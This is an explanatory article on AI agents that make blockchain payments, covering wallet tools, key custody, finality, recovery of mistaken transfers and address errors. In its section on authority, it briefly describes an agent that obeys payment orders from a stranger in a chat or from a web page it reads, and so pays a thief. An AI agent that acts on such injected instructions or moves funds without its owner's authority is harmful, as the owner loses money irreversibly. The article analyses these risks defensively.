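# AI agents handling real funds on blockchains: wrong addresses, wrong amounts and injected instructions

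## How an AI agent comes to move money on a blockchain

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that turn its output into actions, such as searching the web or booking a room. If one of those tools controls a cryptocurrency wallet, the agent can respond to a chat message by making a payment on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together under agreed rules. No bank runs the ledger, and nobody can reverse a payment once it has settled.

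*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, points out that a bad blockchain transaction can lose money for good, whereas a bad query to an ordinary web service, such as a weather service, gives the user the wrong weather. Blockchains are also a more hostile setting than ordinary web services, because anyone can see pending transactions and some traders make a business of getting their own in first.

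Agents vary in how much they decide for themselves. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) sorts blockchain agents by what the user gives them. A conversational agent gets a question, such as how much ether the user holds, and typically only reads blockchain data. An instruction-following agent gets a command, such as to swap one token for another, and turns it into a transaction. A goal-directed agent gets an aim, such as the best return at a tolerable risk, and works out its own transactions over many steps. The paper describes goal-directed agents as largely experimental, but they are the extreme case because they can make payments for which no human named a recipient or an amount.

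### Accounts, keys and tokens

An *account* is an entry on the ledger that can hold funds. Its *address* is the string of characters that identifies it. On Ethereum and the many networks modelled on it, an address is "0x" followed by 40 hexadecimal digits. An ordinary account has a *private key*, a secret number whose holder can sign valid transactions for the account. A signature is calculated from the transaction and the key, and anyone can check it against the address without learning the key. A *wallet* is the software or smart contract through which somebody controls the account's funds. The funds stay on the ledger, and a wallet program usually guards the key. Algithami calls the power to sign a bearer asset, because anyone who has the key can use it. No one can restrict or cancel a private key the way a company can a password it issues for a web service.

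A *smart contract* is a program on the blockchain that has its own address and can hold and move funds by its own rules. Most *tokens*, which are units of value other than the network's own currency, are created by smart contracts. USDC, a token that the company Circle issues and redeems for dollars, is essentially a table of addresses and balances with rules for changing them. The table records balances as whole numbers of *base units*, the smallest possible amounts of a currency or token. One USDC is a million base units. Other tokens divide far more finely. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure for WETH, a token version of Ethereum's currency ether, as a one followed by eighteen zeros.

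A token's owner can transfer tokens, which moves them at once, or grant an *approval*, which lets another account or contract withdraw tokens up to a stated amount. Granting an approval changes no balance, but the approved account or contract can later send those tokens to any address.

A *swap* exchanges one token for another, usually through a smart contract that first needs an approval to take the token the trader is giving up. The price depends on the market when the transaction executes, which may be seconds after the trader checked it. Traders therefore set a *slippage limit*, the least they will accept from the swap, and the transaction fails if it would return less. Privy, which signs transactions for other companies' software, includes a field for this limit in its transfer requests, with a sample value that allows one percent slippage.

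Every transaction also requires a *fee* to pay the computers that execute it. The fee is normally due in the network's own currency, so an account with a thousand USDC and no ether can be unable to send the USDC. Makers of agent wallets have largely solved this problem for agents. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, the documentation for a wallet that agents operate by typed commands, states that users pay no fees on payments, and Circle covers the fees on its agent wallets up to a cap.

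### One request, from sentence to settlement

Suppose a user types "send Alice 25 USDC". *Agentic Wallets*, Sei's guide for developers on its blockchain, divides what happens next into four steps: the agent decides, a software library builds the transaction, a policy engine checks it, and isolated hardware signs it. Breaking the process into smaller steps shows more clearly where the model's role ends.

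The model first reads one long text that contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. Some products also include a "skill", a page of written directions for using a particular command. The user's request is one line in this text. The model has to work out from the text alone that somebody wants a payment made, and whether that person is entitled to request it.

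The agent then chooses a tool. AgentKit, a toolkit from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gives an agent three basic wallet operations by default, according to Coinbase's *Wallet Management*: get the wallet's details, get a balance and make a transfer. The model outputs a structured call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its fields. Ordinary code can reject a malformed call, but it can't determine whether the transfer was the right thing to do.

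The model has the most room for error when it fills in the fields. Coinbase's *Send USDC* describes a command that takes an amount, a recipient and, optionally, a network. The recipient must be an address or a name from the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), a public directory that maps names such as alice.eth to addresses. A model told to pay "Alice" must therefore find her address or ENS name, perhaps in a contact list or an earlier message, or by asking. If the model leaves out the network, the command defaults to Base, a network that Coinbase launched.

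An amount such as 25 is simpler to handle, but toolkits differ in how they divide the work between the model and the code. Coinbase's send command reads 25 as dollars, but treats a number above 100 with no decimal point as base units. The token-transfer tool in Coinbase's Python version of AgentKit accepted only a positive whole number of base units, so the model had to do the multiplication. *Smart Transfer Action*, documentation from a smaller vendor, Arqen, describes a tool in which the model writes the amount as a person would ("1.5") and code does the rest. All of these interfaces are reasonable, but a model that has learned one convention may later have to use another.

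Ordinary code handles the next few steps without the model. If the model supplied a name, Coinbase's command looks it up on Ethereum's main network and displays both the name and the address it found. The code then encodes the payment. A small open-source tool in the Glama directory follows a typical order. It reads the number of decimal places from the token's contract, converts the amount, simulates the transfer on a copy of the chain, and only then signs and sends the transaction. The transaction goes to the USDC contract, not to Alice, and calls that contract's transfer function with two values, an address and the number 25,000,000. On Ethereum-type networks this instruction takes 68 bytes, of which four identify the function, 32 hold the address and 32 hold the amount.

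By this point, the transaction no longer contains the name "Alice" or the sentence it came from. This is why *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic commerce, lists among the field's main difficulties verifying that the action in the encoded transaction matches the intent the model formed. A later program can check that the address is well formed, but it cannot check that the address is Alice's unless it has a separate record to compare it with.

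Next, a policy engine may compare the transaction with spending limits or a list of permitted recipients. The signer then signs those exact bytes, normally without access to the conversation. Some products also have a person review the transaction at this point. In Base's *Send Tokens*, the assistant's tool call produces a link that the user opens to review the recipient, amount and fee, and nothing is sent until the user confirms. In the sample exchanges for elizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents, the user asks for a transfer to a long hexadecimal address, and the agent announces the transfer without first asking the user anything.

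Last, the network executes the transaction. Its computers check the signature, the sequence number that stops anyone from replaying the transaction, and whether the fee can be paid. They then run the USDC contract, which subtracts 25,000,000 from one row of its table and adds it to another, or fails if the balance is too small. The contract contains no information about who owns either row. Meanwhile, the wallet software waits for the result. For example, software from Turnkey, another signing company, queries the transaction's status until it reaches a final state. The result goes back to the model as text, and the model outputs a message to the user that Alice has her money.

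Many agent payments take a shorter route. Under x402, a protocol for paying web services, a server answers a request with a message that payment is due, naming a network, a token, a recipient and an amount. The agent's wallet signs an authorization for that payment, and a *facilitator*, a service that works for the merchant, submits it to the blockchain, so the agent never broadcasts a transaction itself (You et al.). In one common form, the signature covers the recipient, the amount and a time window, and works only once. The model doesn't have to find an address or convert an amount, because the merchant's server has supplied both. It only has to decide whether to pay on terms written by someone other than the payer.

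### Who holds the key

The path is much the same for most agents up to the signature. There the products part company.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent's own software holds the private key. elizaOS's plugin for Ethereum-type networks works this way. Its developers warn that the key gives full control of the wallet, that the plugin sets no spending limits, and that "any action the LLM selects will execute". They recommend a separate wallet with limited funds. Before a transfer, the code checks only that the settings contain a wallet key, then extracts the payment details from the message. elizaOS keeps the keys in the memory of the program's environment while the agent runs, and also saves them to a configuration file that only the owning user account can read. The agent itself can presumably read that file if it has a tool that opens files.

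Holding the key in software is still better than exposing it to the model. Base's *Wallet Setup* warns against asking an agent to generate its own key in conversation, because the key then stays in the chat history, which is logged and cached, and anyone with access to that history can extract it.

In the second arrangement, a company holds the key and signs on request. With the Coinbase agentic wallet, the user or agent logs in with a one-time code sent by email, and the private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure. Coinbase still calls the product a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent", so the term "self-custody" does not reliably show where a key is stored. Circle's Agent Wallets split the key into two shares, both needed to sign. The agent sees neither share, and Circle says it cannot move funds without the user's involvement. Privy and Turnkey sell similar signing services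 to developers.

The agent instead holds a credential. OpenSea's *Set up an onchain agent*, a guide from the marketplace for digital collectibles, explains that the provider keeps the private key and the agent has an API key, a password for software, that authorizes signing requests. This limits theft, because somebody who copies the API key can spend only until the provider cancels it, and only within any limits the provider sets. On its own, the arrangement does not stop a bad request from the agent itself. *SoK* describes the danger as an agent tricked into "revealing or misusing" its credentials. A signing service addresses the revealing, but when an agent misuses its credentials, the provider still receives a properly authorized request.

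The remaining option is to make the account itself a smart contract, with rules that the network enforces on every payment. Circle offers developers wallets of this type, called modular wallets, and Arqen's toolkit sends its transfers through one. The delegation framework of MetaMask, a widely used wallet, shows how an agent can be given access to such an account. As You and colleagues describe it, the owner signs a delegation that lets another party make the account act. Without conditions, the delegation lets that party call any function of any contract, for any amount, with no end date. Conditions can cap the total, allow a fixed sum per period, or set an end date. For each condition, a small contract runs before and after the action and can cancel the action. The owner of an ordinary account can also add smart contract code to it by signing an authorization that installs the code.

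Where a rule is enforced matters more than how strict it is. A signing company's limit holds only while the company applies it and nobody breaks into the company, while a limit in the account's own contract binds anyone who acts under the delegation, including a thief with the agent's stolen key. However, the contract can check only what appears in the transaction. It can limit the agent to 25 USDC a week, but it can't check whether this week's 25 should have gone to Alice.

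In practice, these arrangements overlap. A smart-contract account still needs a signature, so either the agent's software or a signing company holds a key for it. AgentKit uses a Coinbase signing service by default, but according to Coinbase's documentation it also accepts a raw private key for Solana, another large blockchain, from the settings of the machine it runs on.

It is hard to say how many people use any of this. The best-documented figure is for x402 and comes from Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which reports research that Visa paid for, with data from the analytics firm Artemis. It gives a total of about $15.0 million across 109.6 million transactions between the protocol's launch in May 2025 and 21 April 2026, excluding test payments and wash trades. That is roughly 14 cents a payment, although the same page gives the average as a fraction of a cent. In an undated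 digest that appears to be from 2026, Dune, a blockchain data company, counted about 462,000 agent transactions on Base for the year to date, from some 99,000 addresses. It also counted only about 21,000 registered agents there, so either most agents never register or the transaction count includes something broader. The Visa and Dune totals measure different things, and neither is broken down by custody arrangement. skills.sh's *send-usdc* (2026), a directory entry for Coinbase's send skill, lists about 3,000 installations since February 2026, but an installation is not the same as a funded wallet. These figures suggest that agents make many payments and that most of them are tiny.

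### Four questions a correct payment must answer

A payment to Alice can go through without an error message and still be wrong. It is right only if the recipient and amount are correct, the agent acted on accurate information, and someone entitled to authorize the payment did so.

To pay the right person, the agent needs the correct address and network. It may have the wrong Alice, an old address of hers, or a look-alike address that somebody planted in the wallet's history. To send the right amount, it needs the correct number, unit and token. A transfer of 25 base units of USDC, worth $0.000025, is as valid as a transfer of $25 in USDC, and 25 of another token is a different amount of money.

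The view of the facts is everything the agent believed when it decided to pay, and it can be wrong. The first attempt may have succeeded, so the agent is now sending a second 25 USDC. The balance may also be out of date. The sample code for elizaOS refreshes its stored wallet data once a minute, which is a long time in a moving market. The payment is then a mistake even if the address is Alice's and the amount is the one the user named.

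Authority concerns who gave the order and what they agreed to. A stranger in a group chat can type "send Alice 25 USDC" as easily as the owner can, and so can the author of a web page that the agent reads. If an agent obeys a thief and pays the thief's address, it has paid the account it was told to pay, but the thief had no right to give the order. People confuse this failure with a wrong address because in both cases the money ends up with someone who should not have it.

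Authority can also fail when the order is genuine, because a valid signature can grant more than the buyer agreed to. You et al. give the example of a person who asks a shopping agent to buy a coffee subscription for at most 25 dollars in USDC, by Friday. The wallet signs a *permit*, a signed message that approves spending. It names the merchant's address, 25 USDC, the right token, the right network and Friday as the deadline, so every field on the screen matches what the buyer wanted. But the deadline only limits when the permit can be submitted. The approval it creates has no end date, and whoever controls the merchant's key next month can use it to send the 25 USDC to any address, even though the buyer agreed only to a single payment to the merchant.

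## Why a confirmed transfer cannot be called back

Most payments that fail one of those four tests still settle normally, and the owner finds out afterwards and wants the money back.

Some bad transactions never take effect, and the owner loses at most the fee. If a wallet holds 20 USDC and the agent signs a transfer of 25, the transfer fails, and the network charges the fee but discards every other change. The same happens when a swap misses its slippage limit. A transaction with an invalid signature costs nothing, because no computer that follows the network's rules will put it in a block.

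A transfer of 25 USDC to the wrong address passes all of these checks, and the agent's software reads the same status as it would for a correct payment.

### The record and the refund

People call blockchain payments irreversible for two separate reasons. The network does not rewrite its record of past transactions, and no institution can order a refund, which would mean taking money from the recipient's account without the recipient's signature.

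The bigger difference from ordinary banking is that normally no one can force a refund. Banks usually reverse a payment by making a second one in the opposite direction, not by erasing the first from their books. In a card chargeback, the cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, and that bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank under rules the merchant accepted in order to take cards. The merchant can contest the chargeback but cannot stop it just by refusing. A bank transfer is harder to undo. The sender's bank sends a recall request, and the recipient's bank will often want its customer's consent before it returns anything. Still, that bank knows who its customer is and may be able to hold the money during the dispute. On a blockchain, a refund is also a second payment, but normally only someone with the recipient's private key can sign it.

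Whether a mistaken payment can be reversed depends largely on who keeps the ledger. In February 2026 an employee of Bithumb, a South Korean exchange, entered bitcoin instead of won when paying out small promotional prizes. The company's internal records then showed roughly 620,000 bitcoin in customers' accounts, although it held only about 40,000. According to CryptoPotato's *Bithumb Wins Lawsuit After Mistakenly Crediting Users With 620,000 BTC*, Bithumb reversed most of the credits that day and later said it had recovered 99.7% of the bitcoin. It could reverse the credits because they were entries in its own database, but it had to sue customers who had already sold some of the bitcoin.

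Singapore International Commercial Court's *SICC Grants Freezing of Crypto Assets Worth S$75 Million in Transfers Dispute* (2026) describes a case in which the operator of a large trading platform says it credited a customer with 2,500 bitcoin in July 2024 because its internal ledger was wrong. It found the error six months later. By then the customer had moved 780 bitcoin, and about 817,000 USDC bought with another 20 bitcoin, to wallets that the platform did not host. The operator froze the customer's accounts and took back the remaining 1,700 bitcoin itself. It had to go to court over the rest, and in March 2026 it won a temporary order that barred the customer from dealing with those assets. When an agent pays a stranger's address from its own wallet, its owner cannot take the funds back directly, as the operator could not take back the 780 bitcoin.

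### Finality on Bitcoin

Finality is the point after which the network will not, or almost certainly will not, undo a transaction. On Bitcoin, finality is probabilistic.

Bitcoin's computers collect transactions into blocks, about one every ten minutes. *Miners* compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of trial and error, and each block contains a fingerprint of the one before it. Everyone treats the chain that took the most computing work as the true record. To undo a payment, an attacker has to secretly build a different chain from a point before the payment and overtake the honest one. Nakamoto calculates the odds of this succeeding in *Bitcoin* (2008), the paper that introduced the currency.

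Let *q* be the attacker's share of the computing power and *p* = 1 − *q* the honest miners' share. The chance that an attacker who is *d* blocks behind ever catches up is (*q*/*p*)^*d*. If the attacker has 10% of the power, *q*/*p* is 1/9, so the chance is 1 in 9 from one block behind and about 1 in 531,000 from six blocks behind.

But the attacker has a head start, having mined in secret while the recipient waits. If the recipient waits for six blocks to follow the payment, the attacker will on average have found 6 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.67, blocks. Nakamoto models the actual number with a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events. For each possible number, he multiplies its probability by the attacker's chance of making up the remaining gap, and adds the results.

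| Blocks the attacker found during the wait | Chance of that | Chance of then catching up | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.3% | 0.0002% | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 34.2% | 0.0017% | 0.000006 |
| 2 | 11.4% | 0.015% | 0.000017 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.14% | 0.000035 |
| 4 | 0.42% | 1.2% | 0.000052 |
| 5 | 0.056% | 11.1% | 0.000063 |
| 6 or more | 0.0069% | 100% | 0.000069 |

The total is 0.000243, or about 1 in 4,100. Most of it comes from the bottom rows, in which the attacker gets lucky early. The figure is somewhat too low because Nakamoto assumes that the honest miners took exactly the average time to mine their six blocks. If they took longer, the attacker also had more time to mine. Allowing for that variation raises the probability to about 0.00059, or 1 in 1,700.

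The recipient has to wait much longer against a stronger attacker. Under Nakamoto's formula, getting the risk below 0.1% takes five blocks if the attacker has 10% of the computing power, 24 if the attacker has 30%, and 340 if the attacker has 45%. At ten minutes a block, 340 blocks take more than two days.

None of this helps an owner whose agent has paid the wrong person. Nakamoto points out that attackers can take back only money they recently spent themselves, since honest computers reject any payment without a valid signature. The "attacker" in the calculation is therefore the payer, and the odds of 1 in 4,100 apply to one who controls a tenth of Bitcoin's computing power. An ordinary payer controls practically none. For the short time before the payment enters a block, such a payer may be able to replace it with a conflicting transaction that offers a higher fee. After that, the wait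 for further blocks protects only the recipient.

### Finality on Ethereum and Solana

Ethereum relies on deposits instead of computing power. Its *validators* lock up ether as a stake and vote on which blocks belong to the record. They vote on a checkpoint roughly every six and a half minutes, and a checkpoint normally becomes final after two rounds in which validators holding at least two-thirds of the stake agree.

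To reverse a finalized block, validators with two-thirds of the stake would also have to vote for a conflicting history. Any two groups that each hold two-thirds of the stake overlap by at least one-third, so validators with at least a third of the stake would have voted for both histories. Their signed votes would prove it, and the network would destroy their deposits, a penalty known as *slashing*. *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a page in Ethereum's developer documentation, puts the cost of reverting a finalized block at no less than one-third of all staked ether. If validators had staked 30 million ether, the attackers would lose at least 10 million.

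A validator can also break the voting rules by accident, for example through faulty software, so a lone offender loses little. eth2book.info's *Technical Overview* describes a small initial penalty, followed 18 days later by a second one that grows with the amount of stake slashed at around the same time. If that amount reaches a third of all stake, the offenders lose everything they staked.

Even attackers willing to pay that price could not take ether out of the recipient's account, which is what the owner of a misdirected payment wants. They might replace the recent history with one in which the payment never happened, but *attack and defense*, from the same documentation, explains that they could not take the recipient's ether because every computer on the network checks each transaction for the sender's signature and a sufficient balance.

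Finality can also be delayed. In May 2023, overloaded validator software twice stopped Ethereum from finalizing blocks for a while. Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* notes that users largely didn't notice, because a transaction in a block looks complete whether or not the block is final. An agent's tools can likewise report a payment as done several minutes before it is final.

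Solana, whose validators also vote with a stake, switched to a new voting system called Alpenglow on 21 October 2026. Anza, the company that built it, says it cuts finality from 12.8 seconds to about 150 milliseconds (The Block, *Anza's Alpenglow goes live on Solana, cutting finality to 150 milliseconds*, 2026). Validators used to send their votes through the blockchain as ordinary transactions, but now they send them directly to each other and bundle them into a certificate. A block is final after one round if validators with 80% of the stake approve it, and takes a slower path if the first round brings between 60% and 80% (Crypto Valley Journal, *Solana Alpenglow upgrade to cut finality to 150 milliseconds*, 2026). Solana's upgrade page describes the 150 milliseconds as an expectation, and figures from before the switch cannot show how the system performs under heavy load.

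On a fast blockchain, a payment is final before anyone can notice an error and react. This speed is less of a disadvantage than it seems, because a Bitcoin payer who spots the mistake after ten minutes usually can't do anything about it either. Any check that could prevent the loss has to happen before the payment is signed.

### When a network's operators move the money

The computers on a blockchain network follow the rules their operators install, so if enough operators agree, they can install a rule that moves someone's money. Ethereum's operators did this in 2016. That June, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, and drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's code prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, and Ethereum's developers used that time to write software that would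 move it, at a chosen block, to a contract from which investors could reclaim their money.

Most operators installed it, and the change took effect on 20 July, about five weeks after the theft. This was a *hard fork*, a change of rules that splits the network if some operators refuse it. Some did refuse, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the equivalent coins. The fork left the record of the theft in place and changed balances from one block onward, which was in effect a refund.

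Polygon, another Ethereum-type network, turned to the same remedy in November 2026. Thieves had taken about 70.5 million POL, the network's own currency, in separate incidents at the betting market Polymarket and the exchange Binance on 29 and 30 October. CryptoPotato's *Polygon Eyes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49 Million POL Stolen* reports that the computers that produce Polygon's blocks first refused transactions from five addresses. This held the money in place but did not cover every route a transaction could take. Polygon reported that someone had attempted a transaction with a fee of about 219,450 POL, and that validators had allegedly been offered cash to help get a transaction through. The proposed fork would set the five balances to zero and credit the same amounts to addresses that the two companies prove they control. EconoTimes' *Polygon Sets Dec. 3 Salvador Test Ahead of Targeted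 POL Recovery Rollout* (2026) reports that, as of 1 December, Polygon Labs planned to test the change on 3 December and aimed to apply it to the live network on 10 December, six weeks after the thefts.

Both cases required a very large theft, coins that did not move for weeks and the consent of most of a network. Polygon itself calls the measure extreme and says it should not become common practice. An owner whose agent has overpaid a supplier by a few thousand dollars has no realistic chance of getting a network to do the same.

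### When a token's issuer steps in

The companies that issue tokens such as USDC and Tether's USDT can act much faster. They can put an address on a blocklist, and the token's contract then rejects any transfer of that token from the address.

Tether and Circle used this power after the Binance theft, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at more than $6 billion. They froze $2.7 billion in the immediate aftermath, according to Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack*. In a Justice Department statement reprinted in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*, a Secret Service official says investigators identified and froze stolen funds "within minutes". The two issuers' freezes still covered less than half of the total. The thieves used more than 20,000 wallets and at least 65,000 transactions in the first week, and bitcoin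 and ether have no issuer that could freeze them.

Freezing the tokens also did not return them. Coin Insider's *U.S. Justice Department Seeks Forfeiture of Over $1.1 Billion in Binance Hack* reports that Circle told investigators it had no technical way to move blocked USDC out of the thieves' addresses. Circle agreed to issue the same amount of new USDC to the US government once a court orders forfeiture, which gives the government legal title. On 23 November, prosecutors requested forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in USDC at 36 addresses. Any return to Binance would come after that order, and Binance covered the loss itself in the meantime.

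A freeze can take minutes, but reissuing the tokens requires a court case. Recovery works only if the issuer is willing and the recipient hasn't yet swapped the tokens. Circle acted voluntarily in the Binance case, while several federal agencies were pursuing a state-backed thief. The owner of 2,500 USDC sent to the wrong address can ask for the same help, but shouldn't count on getting it.

### When the recipient gives it back

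The simplest remedy is for the recipient to send the money back, which can take minutes and costs one fee. But the recipient has to hold a working key, and the payer has to reach and persuade them. An address does not reveal its owner's name or email, and some addresses have no owner. Recipients sometimes return only part of what they received, as happened with the tokens taken from a wallet linked to xAI's chatbot, Grok.

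If the recipient refuses, the payer can sue. A court order binds a person, who must then sign a transaction or pay in some other way. The Canadian case *Copytrack v Wall*, whose judgment is reprinted in *De-Crypting Recovery of Cryptocurrencies 101* (Cole and Thandi, 2021), shows both the promise and the weakness of suing.

Copytrack, a Singapore company, had sold a man named Brian Wall 530 of its own CPY tokens, worth about 780 Canadian dollars. On 15 February 2018 it mistakenly sent him approximately 530 ether, worth about 495,000 Canadian dollars. Copytrack noticed and asked for the ether back the same day. Wall moved it to an account at an exchange, and a day later agreed to return it and asked for an address. Copytrack never got it back. The ether went to Wall's own wallet, and on 25 February it was moved to five others. Wall, who died in May, the day after the hearing, had said an intruder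 took it. The judge described that claim as little more than a bald assertion.

In September the court authorized Copytrack to trace and recover the ether "in whatsoever hands" it was held. It ruled on the simple ground that the ether undisputedly belonged to Copytrack, without deciding whether cryptocurrency counts as "goods", which Copytrack's original claims depended on. Oxford Law Blogs' *Cryptocurrency Transactions* (2018) argued that such an order could be effective, because anyone can follow coins along the public ledger and an exchange that receives them would probably obey a court in its own country. But the order came almost seven months after the mistake, and the judgment does not show that Copytrack ever got the ether back.

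A court can order repayment without reversing a blockchain transaction, and recovery is easier when the recipient has other property. After the exchange Bybit credited a business partner with 15.3 million USDT through a computer error, a South Korean court ordered him to return the 1.7 million still outstanding. The Asia Business Daily's *Erroneous USDT Payment Worth 20.2 Billion Won* adds that he must pay about 2.5 billion won if the return of the tokens cannot be enforced. In Australia, the exchange Crypto.com sent a woman about A$10.5 million when it meant to refund A$100, and noticed seven months later. BusinessWorld's *Crypto app mistakenly transfers $7M to woman owed $70 refund* (2022) reports that the court ordered the sale of a house bought with part of the money.

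When a recipient is anonymous, the victim has no known property, such as a house, to claim against. In a recent English fraud case, the court let the victims serve legal papers by sending a token, or a short message containing a link, to the addresses that had received the money. It then gave judgment against unidentified people. According to Mondaq's *Served On The Blockchain*, the victims still could not serve the papers at three of the addresses. Even at the others, they can recover coins only if the holder obeys the judgment or the coins reach a company that will.

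Tracing can also lead to the wrong person. A fraud victim named Jones won an order against the exchange Huobi over 89.6 bitcoin, based on an investigator's report. Huobi complied, then took the equivalent from the account of Kyrrex, another trading platform. The tracing turned out to be flawed, and the English Court of Appeal set the order aside after Kyrrex challenged it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Of Appeal Sets Aside Order For Delivery Up Of Bitcoin* (2026) puts the value of the bitcoin taken from Kyrrex at nearly £1.7 million under the original order and more than £5 million by October 2024.

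The legal grounds for recovering funds vary between countries. Under a 2026 High Court ruling in England, the victim of a cryptocurrency theft cannot sue for *conversion*, the usual claim against someone who wrongly keeps another person's goods, because conversion applies only to physical things. Mondaq's *Theft Or Conversion?* (2026) identifies *unjust enrichment*, a claim against somebody who has gained at another's expense without a legal reason, as one of the remaining claims. The ruling is less of a setback for a mistaken payer than for a theft victim, since a mistaken payment is the textbook case of unjust enrichment, but the payer still has to find someone to sue.

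### Building in a way back

A payer can also arrange for a refund before sending anything, for example through escrow. In his paper, Nakamoto argues that irreversible payments protect sellers from fraud and suggests that escrow could protect buyers.

In an *escrow*, the buyer pays into a smart contract rather than to the seller. The contract releases the money when the buyer confirms delivery, or when an arbitrator both sides have accepted decides who should get it. If an agent has entered the wrong seller or the wrong amount, the owner can object while the money is still in the contract. It is hard to choose a default for when nobody responds. If the contract pays the seller, an owner who isn't watching the agent loses the protection, but if it refunds the buyer, an honest seller can deliver the goods and get nothing. With either default, the seller has to wait for the money and trust the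 arbitrator. Escrow also doesn't protect money that an agent sends directly to an address.

Delayed settlement works without an arbitrator. The owner's wallet is a smart contract that holds each outgoing payment for, say, 24 hours, during which the owner can cancel it. The DAO's waiting period had a similar effect by accident, and without it the investors would probably have had nothing left to recover. The disadvantage again falls on the recipient, because the payer can still cancel the payment during that day. A careful merchant will not deliver until the day is over, so the arrangement is useless for an agent that needs to buy data in the middle of a task.

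*ERC-20R and ERC-721R*, a 2022 paper by Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh of Stanford University, proposes tokens whose transfers can be reversed for a limited period. The recipient gets the tokens at once, but during that period the sender can ask a panel of judges to freeze the disputed amount. The judges then decide whether to send it back. Once the period ends, the transfer is permanent.

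This would help with an honest mistake even if the recipient were anonymous or hostile, when neither a polite request nor a court is reliable. But it would also let dishonest payers receive goods and then claim that the payment was a mistake. The judges would need evidence about events off the blockchain, such as what the owner told the agent. Swaps are a particular problem because a thief could exchange reversible tokens for ordinary ether and leave, and the freeze would then fall on whoever had supplied the ether in good faith. Traders would therefore probably refuse recently transferred tokens or pay less for them, so honest recipients' tokens would be worth a little less until the period ran out.

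Nakamoto argues in his opening paragraphs that reversible payments force merchants to be wary of their customers and ask them for more information than they would otherwise need, and that the cost of settling disputes makes very small payments impractical. Agents make such small payments, and no human arbitrator could review a dispute over an average x402 payment of 14 cents. Reversibility makes more sense for the rare large transfer, where a day's delay would harm the recipient much less than a mistake would harm the payer.

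## Sending to the wrong address

A payment has gone to the wrong address when the transaction specifies an account where the intended payee would not receive it. Checking this requires knowing whom the owner meant to pay, which address that payee uses, and on which network. An agent can copy an address exactly and still send the payment to the wrong place, because the payee may have moved to a new address or may control the copied one only on another network.

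Paying a forged invoice is a failure of authority, not a wrong address.

### Who can sign for the wrong address

The owner's chance of getting the money back depends mostly on whether anybody can sign for the address that received it.

| Error | Who can move the money afterwards |
|---|---|
| Miscopied address | Almost certainly nobody |
| Invented address | Nobody, if the digits are random; if the model recalled a real address, whoever has its key |
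| Placeholder, such as the null address | Nobody |
| Right address, wrong network | Usually the payee, if it is an ordinary account; perhaps nobody, if it is a smart contract |
| Contract with no way to release the funds | Nobody, unless its operators can change the code |
| Outdated address | The payee, a company the payee used to use, or nobody |
| Look-alike planted by a thief | The thief |

A miscopied address almost certainly has no owner, because people use so few of the possible addresses. An address has 40 hexadecimal digits, so there are 16^40, or about 1.5 × 10^48, possibilities. Even if ten billion addresses had owners, the chance that a random one belonged to somebody would be about 1 in 10^38.

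*Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) searched two years of transfers of dollar-pegged tokens for payments sent to mistyped addresses. The transfers were on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain (BSC), a similar network with lower fees. A payment counted as a typing mistake if the receiving address had never sent any tokens and more than 20 of its 40 digits matched an address the payer had used before, which is too many for a thief to match on purpose. The study found 681 such payments by 501 users, worth about $5.5 million. About 85% of the wrong addresses were one edit away from the right one. Typical mistakes were hitting a neighbouring key, swapping two characters or confusing "b" with "d".

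An address that a model invents usually has no owner, like a mistyped one, but a model may also recall a real address from its training data. That could be worse, because the address's private key may be public. In *Lost in Blockchain Address Misuse*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues collected 16 million exposed private keys in a dataset built from GitHub and Stack Exchange, two sites where programmers post code and questions. Language models learn from such pages, so one could plausibly reproduce an address from a tutorial. If the tutorial also printed the private key, anyone who has read it can take the money sent to that address.

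The *null address*, 40 zeros, is a common placeholder in code. Nobody has a key for it. Many token contracts reject transfers to it, but the network accepts ether sent there.

Sending to the right address on the wrong network is often the mildest of these errors. The same private key controls the same address on every Ethereum-compatible network, so if Alice holds her own key, she can usually switch networks and collect the money. If her address belongs to an exchange, she has to ask the exchange to recover it.

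Sending to a smart contract is riskier, because the contract exists only on the networks where somebody has installed it. In 2022 the Optimism Foundation sent 20 million OP tokens to an address where Wintermute, a trading firm, had a contract on Ethereum but not on the Optimism network. An attacker created a contract at that address on Optimism before Wintermute did and took control of the tokens, but later returned most of them.

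Shao and colleagues describe a related mistake, in which someone treats an address as a contract when no contract is there. Ethereum transfers any ether attached to the call, runs no code and marks the transaction as successful, so an agent's software would report no problem. Counting both this mistake and the exposed keys, the researchers identified 65,340 high-risk addresses on Ethereum and BSC, with losses of more than $574.8 million.

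Even an existing contract can trap money, because it can move funds only in the ways its code allows. The WETH contract, for instance, has no function for sending out WETH that was transferred to its own address. An agent could easily confuse the token contract's address with the recipient's, because every token payment includes both.

Sending funds to an outdated address may do no harm if the payee still has the old key. Looking up an ENS name at the time of payment gives the current address, but Tsuchiya and colleagues point out that somebody else can register a name after it expires. They also cite earlier research that found more than 26,000 blockchain names that imitate other names with slight misspellings.

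### Ethereum's mixed-case checksum

A *checksum* is extra information in an address that lets software detect copying errors. Ethereum addresses originally had none. A later standard, EIP-55, encodes one in the capitalization of the address's letters, so the address doesn't get longer. This works because the hexadecimal digits *a* to *f* have the same value in upper or lower case.

To write an address with its checksum, software puts it in lower case and calculates a *hash*, a string of digits derived from the 40 characters. It then capitalizes each letter whose corresponding digit in the hash is 8 or higher. Software that receives the address repeats the calculation and rejects the address if any letter has the wrong case.

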